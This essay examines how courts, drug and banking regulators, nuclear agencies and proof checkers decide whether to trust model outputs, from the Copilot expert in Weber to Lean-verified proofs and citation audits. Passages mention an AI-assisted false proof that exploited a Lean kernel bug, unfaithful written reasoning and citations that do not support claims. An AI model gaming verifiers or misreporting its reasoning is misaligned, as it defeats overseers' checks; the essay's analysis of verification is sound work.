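The expert in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court, had kept no such record. The beneficiary of a New York family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds of an earlier sale would have earned in an investment fund, and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. At trial, Ranson couldn't remember what he had typed, or say which sources Copilot had used or how it worked.

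Judge Jonathan Schopf himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 in the fund at the end of 2004 would have grown to by January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He acknowledged that the differences were small but thought any variation called the program's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. eDiscovery Today (2024) notes that he contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele in *Wakefield*, where experts had explained the mathematics at such a hearing.

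The judge's improvised test was sensible, but it measured only whether the answers agreed with each other. They differed by about 0.3%, which hardly matters in a damages claim, but even three identical answers could all have been wrong. Comparing one answer with the fund's published returns would have been more informative. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was reliable enough for court, and cited its reply that experts should verify its output. Because that reply is a model's statement about itself, it is weak evidence for or against Copilot's reliability.

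*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that no special rule for AI was necessary because experts already have to show their work. An expert who used a spreadsheet would have to hand it over, and one who used a chatbot should hand over the prompts. The argument is right about Ranson, who had failed an ordinary requirement. But the other side can rerun a spreadsheet and get the same numbers, whereas the same prompt may give a different answer a month later. Disclosure before trial at least gives the other side time to test the chatbot. Draft Rule 707 would not apply to such a case, even in federal court, because it covers output offered without an expert.

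In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general defended a state law restricting election deepfakes in federal court and submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had apparently generated citations in response to notes he had left himself to add them. He stood by his opinions, but Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. She objected to his signing a statement under penalty of perjury without checking it, not to his use of AI.

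A judge who isn't a specialist has to take much of an expert's declaration on trust, and the citations are among the few parts that anyone can check easily. Errors in them are evidence of how carefully the expert did the rest, which is a reason for the ruling even though Hancock's opinions may well have been correct. Errors in the parts of a model's written reasons that can be checked are likewise evidence about the rest, but nobody has sworn to those reasons and the model faces no penalty if they are false.

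Courts have since concentrated on requiring people to check AI-generated material. A New York policy that took effect on 1 June 2026 offers judges a model rule under which anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and ensure that it contains no fabricated material. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) reports that a public database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters. Williams also finds that New York's official guidance repeatedly calls for error rates and independent tests that don't exist for legal work. Without them, nobody can determine how much checking is enough.

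Careful reading also catches only some kinds of error. A lawyer can look up an invented case in a minute, and such a check would have saved Hancock's declaration. But if a model's account of the evidence omits a controlling precedent or an inconvenient document, a reader can't tell from the text, and Williams points out that the only way to find the omission is to redo the work.

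## What do regulators ask for before they rely on a model?

As a condition of approval, a regulator can demand much of what defendants and borrowers struggle to get, including test results, development records and data on later outcomes. It usually asks only whether the model is reliable enough for a stated context of use, meaning the question the output will help answer and the role the output will play in answering it. A model that predicts liver damage from a molecule's structure may be good enough for choosing which of 50 compounds to test first, but not for replacing the tests. Regulators want more evidence when the output has more influence on the decision and when a mistake would do more harm.

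### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this approach to medicines in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In writing the guidance, the agency drew partly on its experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

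In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their medical details and laboratory results, so they can go home.

The first step is to define the question, here which participants can safely skip the hospital stay. The second is to define the context of use. For Drug A, the model alone would decide who goes home. The third step is to assess the model's risk, which combines its influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. Influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequences are severe because someone could have the reaction at home. The FDA's other example, Drug B, comes out differently:

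| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home? | Do the vials hold the right volume? |
| Model's role | Decides alone | Checks every vial, while the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of an error | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible. The plan describes the model, the reasons for choosing it, its training data and limitations, and how the company kept the test data separate. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will review the output, the company should test the person and the model together, because having a risk score did not reduce the number of mistakes judges made in Dane County. The FDA may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, or for all of it and more if the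 model is high-risk.

The company then carries out the plan (step five) and reports the results, including any departures from the plan (step six). It either submits the report or keeps it for inspectors. In the last step, the company and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can test it more rigorously, add data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give the model a smaller role.

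Giving the model a smaller role may be the only practical choice for Drug A. Suppose 2% of participants have the reaction, and the company wants to show that the model misses no more than 1% of those reactions. Even if the model missed none, the company would need about 300 people who had the reaction, and so about 15,000 participants, far more than most trials have. It could instead keep low-risk participants in the clinic for the hours when most reactions begin and phone them overnight. The model would no longer be the only safeguard, so weaker evidence might be enough.

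The Drug B example shows how a company could underestimate a model's influence. Suppose 1 vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each batch. The sample has only about a 2% chance of including an underfilled vial. Sampling would reveal a machine that underfilled a whole batch, but the model is almost the only check for isolated faults. The FDA rates the model's influence as low, but it seems higher than that.

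### A draft that still matters

The FDA had apparently not finalised the guidance by mid-October 2026. The agency's own page calls it a draft, as does IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 16 October. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, which made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA's drug centre has nevertheless added guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

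According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the biotechnology trade group BIO wants the FDA to state explicitly that models with little or no risk need no credibility plan or report. But the company makes the first assessment of risk, and the FDA can't check it unless the company writes it down. A full report on a harmless model would waste time, so a page covering the first three steps would be a reasonable compromise.

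Even a final version would only be a recommendation, so a company may use another method. But the company still has to convince the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is too weak. Companies therefore have more reason to follow the draft than its legal status suggests.

### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency adopted a similar position earlier, in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The agency asks for more scrutiny where a system could harm patients or substantially affect a regulatory decision. The paper is final, but it describes principles and leaves detailed guidance for later.

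The EMA is more specific than the FDA about changes to a model. In a late-stage trial, the company must freeze and document the model before anyone sees which treatment each participant received. The EMA does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial. If the company changes the model after opening the data, the results no longer count as confirmation that the drug works. For high-risk uses, the company should also test the model on newly collected data. If the model fails its final test, the company needs a new test dataset for the next version.

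These rules prevent a company from testing versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a useless model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A party in a court case can likewise privately try several thresholds in a DNA program or several wordings of a prompt, and the court usually sees the evidence only after the party has chosen one.

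The EMA also prefers transparent models. A company may use a black box if it shows that interpretable models don't perform well enough or aren't robust enough. The EMA then wants explanations from methods such as LIME and Shapley values whenever possible. Those explanations are weak evidence on their own, but the EMA can also request the model's full architecture, development logs and training data, so it can investigate an explanation that looks suspicious. The FDA asks companies to justify their choice of model but endorses no particular technique.

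In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). The principles include a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and periodic re-evaluation. They are too general to settle the difference over black boxes, since developers need only consider interpretability along with performance. More detailed European rules are coming. In February, the EMA told industry representatives that it was preparing guidance on clinical development and on monitoring side effects, and that an annex on AI in manufacturing was being revised after about 1,300 public comments.

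### Effective challenge in banks

A large bank may use hundreds of models to estimate defaults, detect fraud and set aside capital. Supervisors cannot examine every model closely, so they expect the bank to do so. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. SR 11-7 said effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

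Suppose a model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should expect 200 defaults, but 260 occur. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 230. The developer may blame a recession, which would make many borrowers default together. A reviewer with the right skills can check whether defaults rose as much on similar loans scored by another model. But the reviewer also needs enough authority to make the bank adjust the model. A reviewer who reports to the developer, or whose bonus depends on the volume of lending, has an incentive to accept the recession as the explanation.

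On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, independence and standing. It also keeps the main checks, such as reviewing a model's design, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring it over time. Under the guidance, banks should be most rigorous with material models. A model's materiality depends on how much business it affects and what it is used for.

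The new guidance is narrower than SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies plan to ask for information about those systems, according to KPMG (2026). They also withdrew the Comptroller's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

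The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. This lets banks avoid pointless paperwork, but it weakens internal reviewers, because an analyst who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer argue that supervisors will object if the bank skips the review.

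Effective challenge also mainly protects the bank. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly refuses Maria a small loan costs the bank a little interest, so the error may seem immaterial to the bank even if it matters a great deal to her. The agencies do treat models that help a bank meet legal requirements as riskier, and these could include models that affect compliance with lending law. But a reviewer whose job is to prevent losses has more reason to look for bad loans the model approved than for good ones it refused.

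### Models bought from vendors

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors may keep the code, data or methodology secret. The agencies say the same principles still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outside experts validate it, and keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

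A bank can do much of this without the code, because it has its own borrowers' records and soon learns who defaults. It can also refuse to buy from a vendor that discloses too little, whereas a defendant can't choose which DNA program the laboratory uses. But if only a few vendors sell a type of model, a small bank may have little bargaining power. The EMA puts more of the burden on the vendor. If others will use a developer's model in high-risk work, the EMA expects the developer to have already provided the details through the agency's qualification process for that specific context of use.

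A mistake in a popular vendor model can affect many banks at once. Under the guidance, each bank should consider whether its own models share data or assumptions, but only a supervisor can easily see that 50 banks rely on the same model.

### How nuclear regulators came to use probabilities

Nuclear regulators had to decide how far to trust complex models long before machine learning was common. They traditionally relied on deterministic rules, which require a plant to survive specified accidents, however unlikely. For example, a plant must be able to cool its reactor after its largest pipe breaks, even if a safety component also fails.

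The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instead estimated how likely accidents were. Its team drew event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. The team multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the results, which gave a chance of a core melt of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary estimated that 100 reactors together were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people or more, with a chance of about one in a million per year.

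In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The data were often poor, and the study had difficulty with human error and with failures that share a cause. If two backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. A fire nearly caused this kind of shared failure on a large scale in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which damaged the cables of many safety systems. Lewis's group also found the study's calculations very hard to follow, which had made peer review difficult.

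Operating experience could not quickly show how accurate the estimate was. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 100 reactors running for 40 years, roughly the American experience since then, would produce an average of 0.2 core melts. At five times that rate, they would produce an average of one. The one that occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because exactly one melt is only about 2.2 times as probable at the higher rate.

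The group nevertheless thought the method was sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It began with minor faults, a stuck valve and operators who misread the situation. The deterministic rules had focused on large pipe breaks, whereas the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. The study's model had therefore been useful for finding weaknesses, even though its overall risk figure was unreliable.

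Regulators later used the method in ways that suited these strengths. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and a 1995 policy encouraged probabilistic analysis as a complement to deterministic rules. Under guidance from 1998, a plant can use this analysis to support a change to its licence, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC considers an increase in the chance of core damage very small if it is below 1 in a million per year. The plant must also keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

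This is an easier context of use than comparing reactors with meteorites. Suppose a reactor's estimated chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000 per year, and a change would raise it by 1 in 2 million. If both estimates were five times too low, the true increase would be 1 in 400,000, which the NRC still calls small and may allow. The deterministic rules also provide some protection if the model has missed an accident.

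### When an agency relies on its own model

When an agency bases a rule on a model, the people it regulates can challenge the model in court. American judges set aside arbitrary agency decisions, but they don't require the best possible model. The agency has to explain its assumptions and methods and answer serious criticisms. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court said that an agency basing a rule on a complex model must open its assumptions and data to public comment and admit uncertainty, and that responsibility for the decision must remain with "the agency rather than the computer".

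In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court rejected one use of a model. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a generic model of how pollutants spread through the air to classify MDI, a chemical used to make plastics, as a high-risk air pollutant. Manufacturers objected that the model treated MDI as a gas, although it is a solid at ordinary temperatures. The court held that the agency had not shown a rational relationship between the model and the chemical's known behaviour. The problem was the context of use, since the model might have worked well for other pollutants.

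The manufacturers had to identify a specific mismatch, but they didn't have to build a better model or show what the right answer was. Once they identified the mismatch, the agency had to justify its choice. The same rule would help a defendant who disputes a DNA program. But the manufacturers had chemists and lawyers, and few individuals affected by a regulation could afford a similar challenge. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, so they may uphold a poor model if the agency explains it well.

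### Why a regulator can rely where a litigant cannot

A regulator's main advantage is that a company usually weakens its own case by withholding information. If a drug company won't say how it tested its model, the FDA can refuse to accept the results. The defendant Martell Chubbs, by contrast, had to show why he needed TrueAllele's source code before he could see it. He failed to do so, and the prosecution could still use the result. A regulator can also agree on a test with the company before the results exist, which makes it harder for the company to choose a favourable method afterwards.

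Regulators can also act on evidence that leaves some doubt, because they can keep collecting data and revise their decisions. The FDA wants companies to monitor models that remain in use, such as those in manufacturing, and to report, where its rules require it, changes that affect performance. A court normally decides once, so if a risk score contributes to a six-year prison sentence, evidence five years later that the score was inaccurate can do little to help the prisoner.

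However, the power to revisit an approval helps only if errors become visible and the regulator acts on them. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. By 2019 that trial had found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Waiting for errors to show up would be unacceptable at a nuclear plant, which is one reason the NRC keeps its deterministic rules. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even good monitoring misses many of the bank's mistakes.

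Regulators depend on companies for most of their evidence, much as courts have depended on TrueAllele's developer. Inspections and the threat of penalties make it riskier for a company to mislead a regulator, but the regulator still needs staff who can recognise a bad test. A regulator may also keep what it learns confidential, so the people affected have to trust its judgement.

A litigant can sometimes benefit from a regulator's work, but only if the context of use is the same. If a regulator had approved COMPAS for assigning people to drug treatment, where a mistake might waste a place on a course, that approval would only weakly support using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison.

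## Which outputs can be checked without trusting the system that made them?

A defendant or a rejected borrower lacks a regulator's powers and staff, but can still test some outputs because checking them takes far less work than producing them. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. That check is equally reliable whether the pair came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

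Few disputed claims are this convenient, and the reviewer usually has to trust something. A computer-checked proof leaves the least to trust.

### Computer-checked proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading those lines at one per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

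Nobody had to read them. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
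4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written.

A reviewer therefore has to trust the statement, the definitions it uses and the checking programs, but not Claude. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) makes the general point that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents.

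Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check, with scripts that let anyone repeat it. A shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, passed six checkers on 26 November. Mathematicians could be confident that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could understand why. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers was still a 265-page working draft, and the central inequality depended on thirteen hypotheses that the draft did not fully prove.

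The main danger is a mistake in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes the faulty version. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. Requiring n to be both at least 3 and below 3 would be worse, because no number meets both conditions and Lean would accept a very short proof of a claim that covers no cases.

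The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to the post, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also passed an outdated copy of a second checker, nanoda. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error the kernel had missed. Lean's creator, de Moura, replies in *Postmortem for Kernel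 Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A search with a specialised AI then found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second checker, provided it is up to date.

Lean now includes a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that runs the checker could still make it accept one, so *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) recommends also using a version translated into another programming language. Breitner, who created the first version of the checker, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

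A valid Lean proof doesn't show that a written argument published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the two arguments do not correspond. The theorem stands because Lean checked the Lean version. But a reader can't rely on the written version to learn why the theorem is true, just as a judge can't rely on a language model's unfaithful reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer.

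Lean can check that a conclusion follows from premises, but most disputes in court are about facts, and no axiom implies that Omar earned $29,000 or that a particular person's blood was on a shirt. Formal proof could still help check the software that courts and lenders use. An attempt to prove that the DNA program FST used every locus would have failed, because its code left some out. A lender could prove that its model never refuses an applicant it would have approved at a lower income. Such proofs wouldn't show how often alleles drop out of a sample or whether a borrower will repay.

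### Calculations that anyone can rerun

A calculation is almost as easy to check as a proof if its author releases the code and data. Suppose an AI system reports that $100,000 would have grown to $162,889 in ten years at 5% a year. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic with a calculator, since 100,000 × 1.05¹⁰ = 162,889. But if fees reduced the annual return to 4.5%, the right figure is $155,297, and rerunning the original code would only repeat the mistake. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the inputs with outside records, such as the fund's statements, and check what the code leaves out.

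Someone also has to do the checking in time to affect the decision. Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's COMPAS figures appeared in 2019, three years after ProPublica published its data, and a defendant awaiting sentence can't wait that long for a volunteer to find an error.

### Claims with sources attached

A language model can attach a source to each factual claim, so a reviewer can open the source instead of trusting the model. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use.

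The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined web addresses cited by ten models and agents and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. In a further experiment, giving three models a simple link-checking program cut the share of dead links to below 1%. A working link may still be irrelevant to the claim it is cited for.

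Citations that don't support their claims are a much bigger problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search the web and write research reports. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The overall figure for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* comes from a survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

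| Study | What it checked | Share not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Medical answers by GPT-4o with web search | About 30% of statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading commercial models | 23% to 61% of cited claims, depending on the model |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 98,020 claims in Google's summaries | About 11% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | 12,175 cited statements in Google's medical summaries | 53% |

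The two Google figures differ so much partly because the audits used different standards. In the first, a claim passed if a reader could infer it from the summary's sources. The second tested whether the cited text supported each statement, and covered only medical questions. Onweller and colleagues were also strict, because they treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. All four studies used software to judge most claims. In the first Google audit, human reviewers agreed with the software on 98 of 100 verdicts.

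A model's citations can get worse when it does more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked, so a reader who only checked that they opened would not have noticed the drop in support.

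A claim may be true even if its cited sources don't support it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis in which a newer model gave more accurate answers, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Despite its greater accuracy, the newer model is therefore worse for a reviewer who has to verify answers from their sources.

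These rates help a reviewer decide how many sources to open. If 30% of a report's citations fail, the chance that ten picked at random all pass is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten checks will almost certainly find at least one failure. If only 5% fail, that chance is 60%, and a reviewer who finds ten good citations can conclude little about the rest.

Exact quotations are easier to check, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. They also seem to introduce fewer errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-Q, a research system in which several AI agents pass information to one another. Only 3.8% of the passages it copied word for word had lost necessary context, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in its researcher agent's notes had a mistake, such as an invented fact or a missing citation. The comparison favours quotations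 somewhat, because losing context was the only way a copied passage could fail.

Checking whether a source is good enough is harder to automate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 16% of the readable pages cited by AI search engines. If one of those pages repeats another model's mistake, a claim backed by an exact quotation of that mistake will still be wrong.

### Sampling in document review

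In American civil cases, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to sort the rest. The other side wants to know how many relevant documents the software missed. The usual measure is recall:

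recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed)

Suppose a review finds 9,500 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones, or 0.5%. That implies the review missed about 500, so it found 9,500 of about 10,000 relevant documents, a recall of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 160 to 1,160, which puts recall between roughly 89% and 98%.

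The lawyers read 1% of the discarded pile, so the result depends on who labels the sample and not on how the software works. If the party's own lawyers had overlooked five more relevant documents among the 1,000, the corrected estimate would be 1,000 missed documents instead of 500, and recall would be about 90%. Letting the other side see the sample would solve much of this problem. Recall also counts all documents equally, even though the 500 missed ones could include the email that decides the case.

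Courts accepted technology-assisted review partly because the alternatives missed more relevant documents than lawyers had thought. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers believed their searches had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but the searches had found about a fifth. In a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, technology-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents on average, and people who read every document found 59%.

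The next year, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case with about three million emails. He held that *Daubert* did not apply, because the software only finds documents and its output is not evidence at trial. That made approval easier than it would be for a face-recognition match. In 2015, Peck wrote that courts will let a party use the method if it wants to.

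### Can sampling work for generated documents?

Williams argues that document review has three properties that made this evidence possible, and that generative tools lack all three:

| Document review | A document written by a generative tool |
|---|---|
| The software sorts a fixed set of documents | Each document is unique |
| People can label a sample at reasonable cost | Checking some outputs takes as much work as writing them again |
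| The standard is a rate, so 95% recall can satisfy it | A single invented precedent may be unacceptable |

The second and third points are strong, but the first proves less than Williams suggests. Although a single brief can't be sampled, a laboratory can test the tool on a sample of the tasks it performs. It could give the tool 300 closed cases in which lawyers have already listed the controlling precedents. If the tool omitted a controlling precedent in 15 of them, its estimated omission rate would be 5%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 8%. Williams calls for tests with known answers in the paper's research agenda. Such tests would be expensive, and the rate would apply only to similar cases and the same version of the tool.

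Whether an output can be checked without trusting the system also depends more on the task than on the technology. When a language model labels emails as relevant or irrelevant, lawyers can still check a sample of the ones it discarded, but they can't check a summary of those emails this way.

Without error rates, law firms tend to rely on procedures. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in which a firm's written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently, but one filed invented material. Automated checking isn't yet a substitute for this verification. In a test on legal briefs with planted errors, the most thorough tool found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

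### Logs, versions and reruns

If nobody can easily check an output, records can at least show where it came from. A useful record includes the exact model version, the settings, the prompt, the documents supplied and the complete output. The product's name isn't enough because, as Williams notes, a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. Rerunning the prompt also requires the provider to keep the old version available, possibly for years before a court needs it.

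Logs can help find the source of an error. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent in AI-Q received with what it wrote, and traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the agent that assembled them. Their automated method agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so any single finding should be checked. Logs can also reveal some omissions. If an agent retrieved an unfavourable precedent and the final brief doesn't mention it, the log shows where it disappeared, though not why. The log can't reveal the omission of a precedent that the search never found.

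A party could also run a prompt ten times and produce only the log of the answer that best supports its case. Filing a hash of the log with the court when the log is made is a partial safeguard. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash later shows that nobody has edited the log since the filing, but it doesn't rule out other runs. The AI provider may have a fuller record, at least for the accounts the court knows about.

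Parties may also dispute access to the logs. According to Williams, New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as records subject to audit and disclosure. But in *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), a New York court held that a litigant's prompts had conditional protection as material prepared for trial. This protection is reasonable because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy. It is harder to justify once a party offers the system's answer as evidence, since the other side then needs the prompt to test that answer.

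Rerunning the recorded system can expose a forged or edited result, because it shows whether the system produces the disputed output. A match doesn't show that the output is accurate. In 1999, the FBI began distributing software with wrong DNA frequencies. That software would have passed a rerun test for 16 years, because each rerun would have used the same frequencies.
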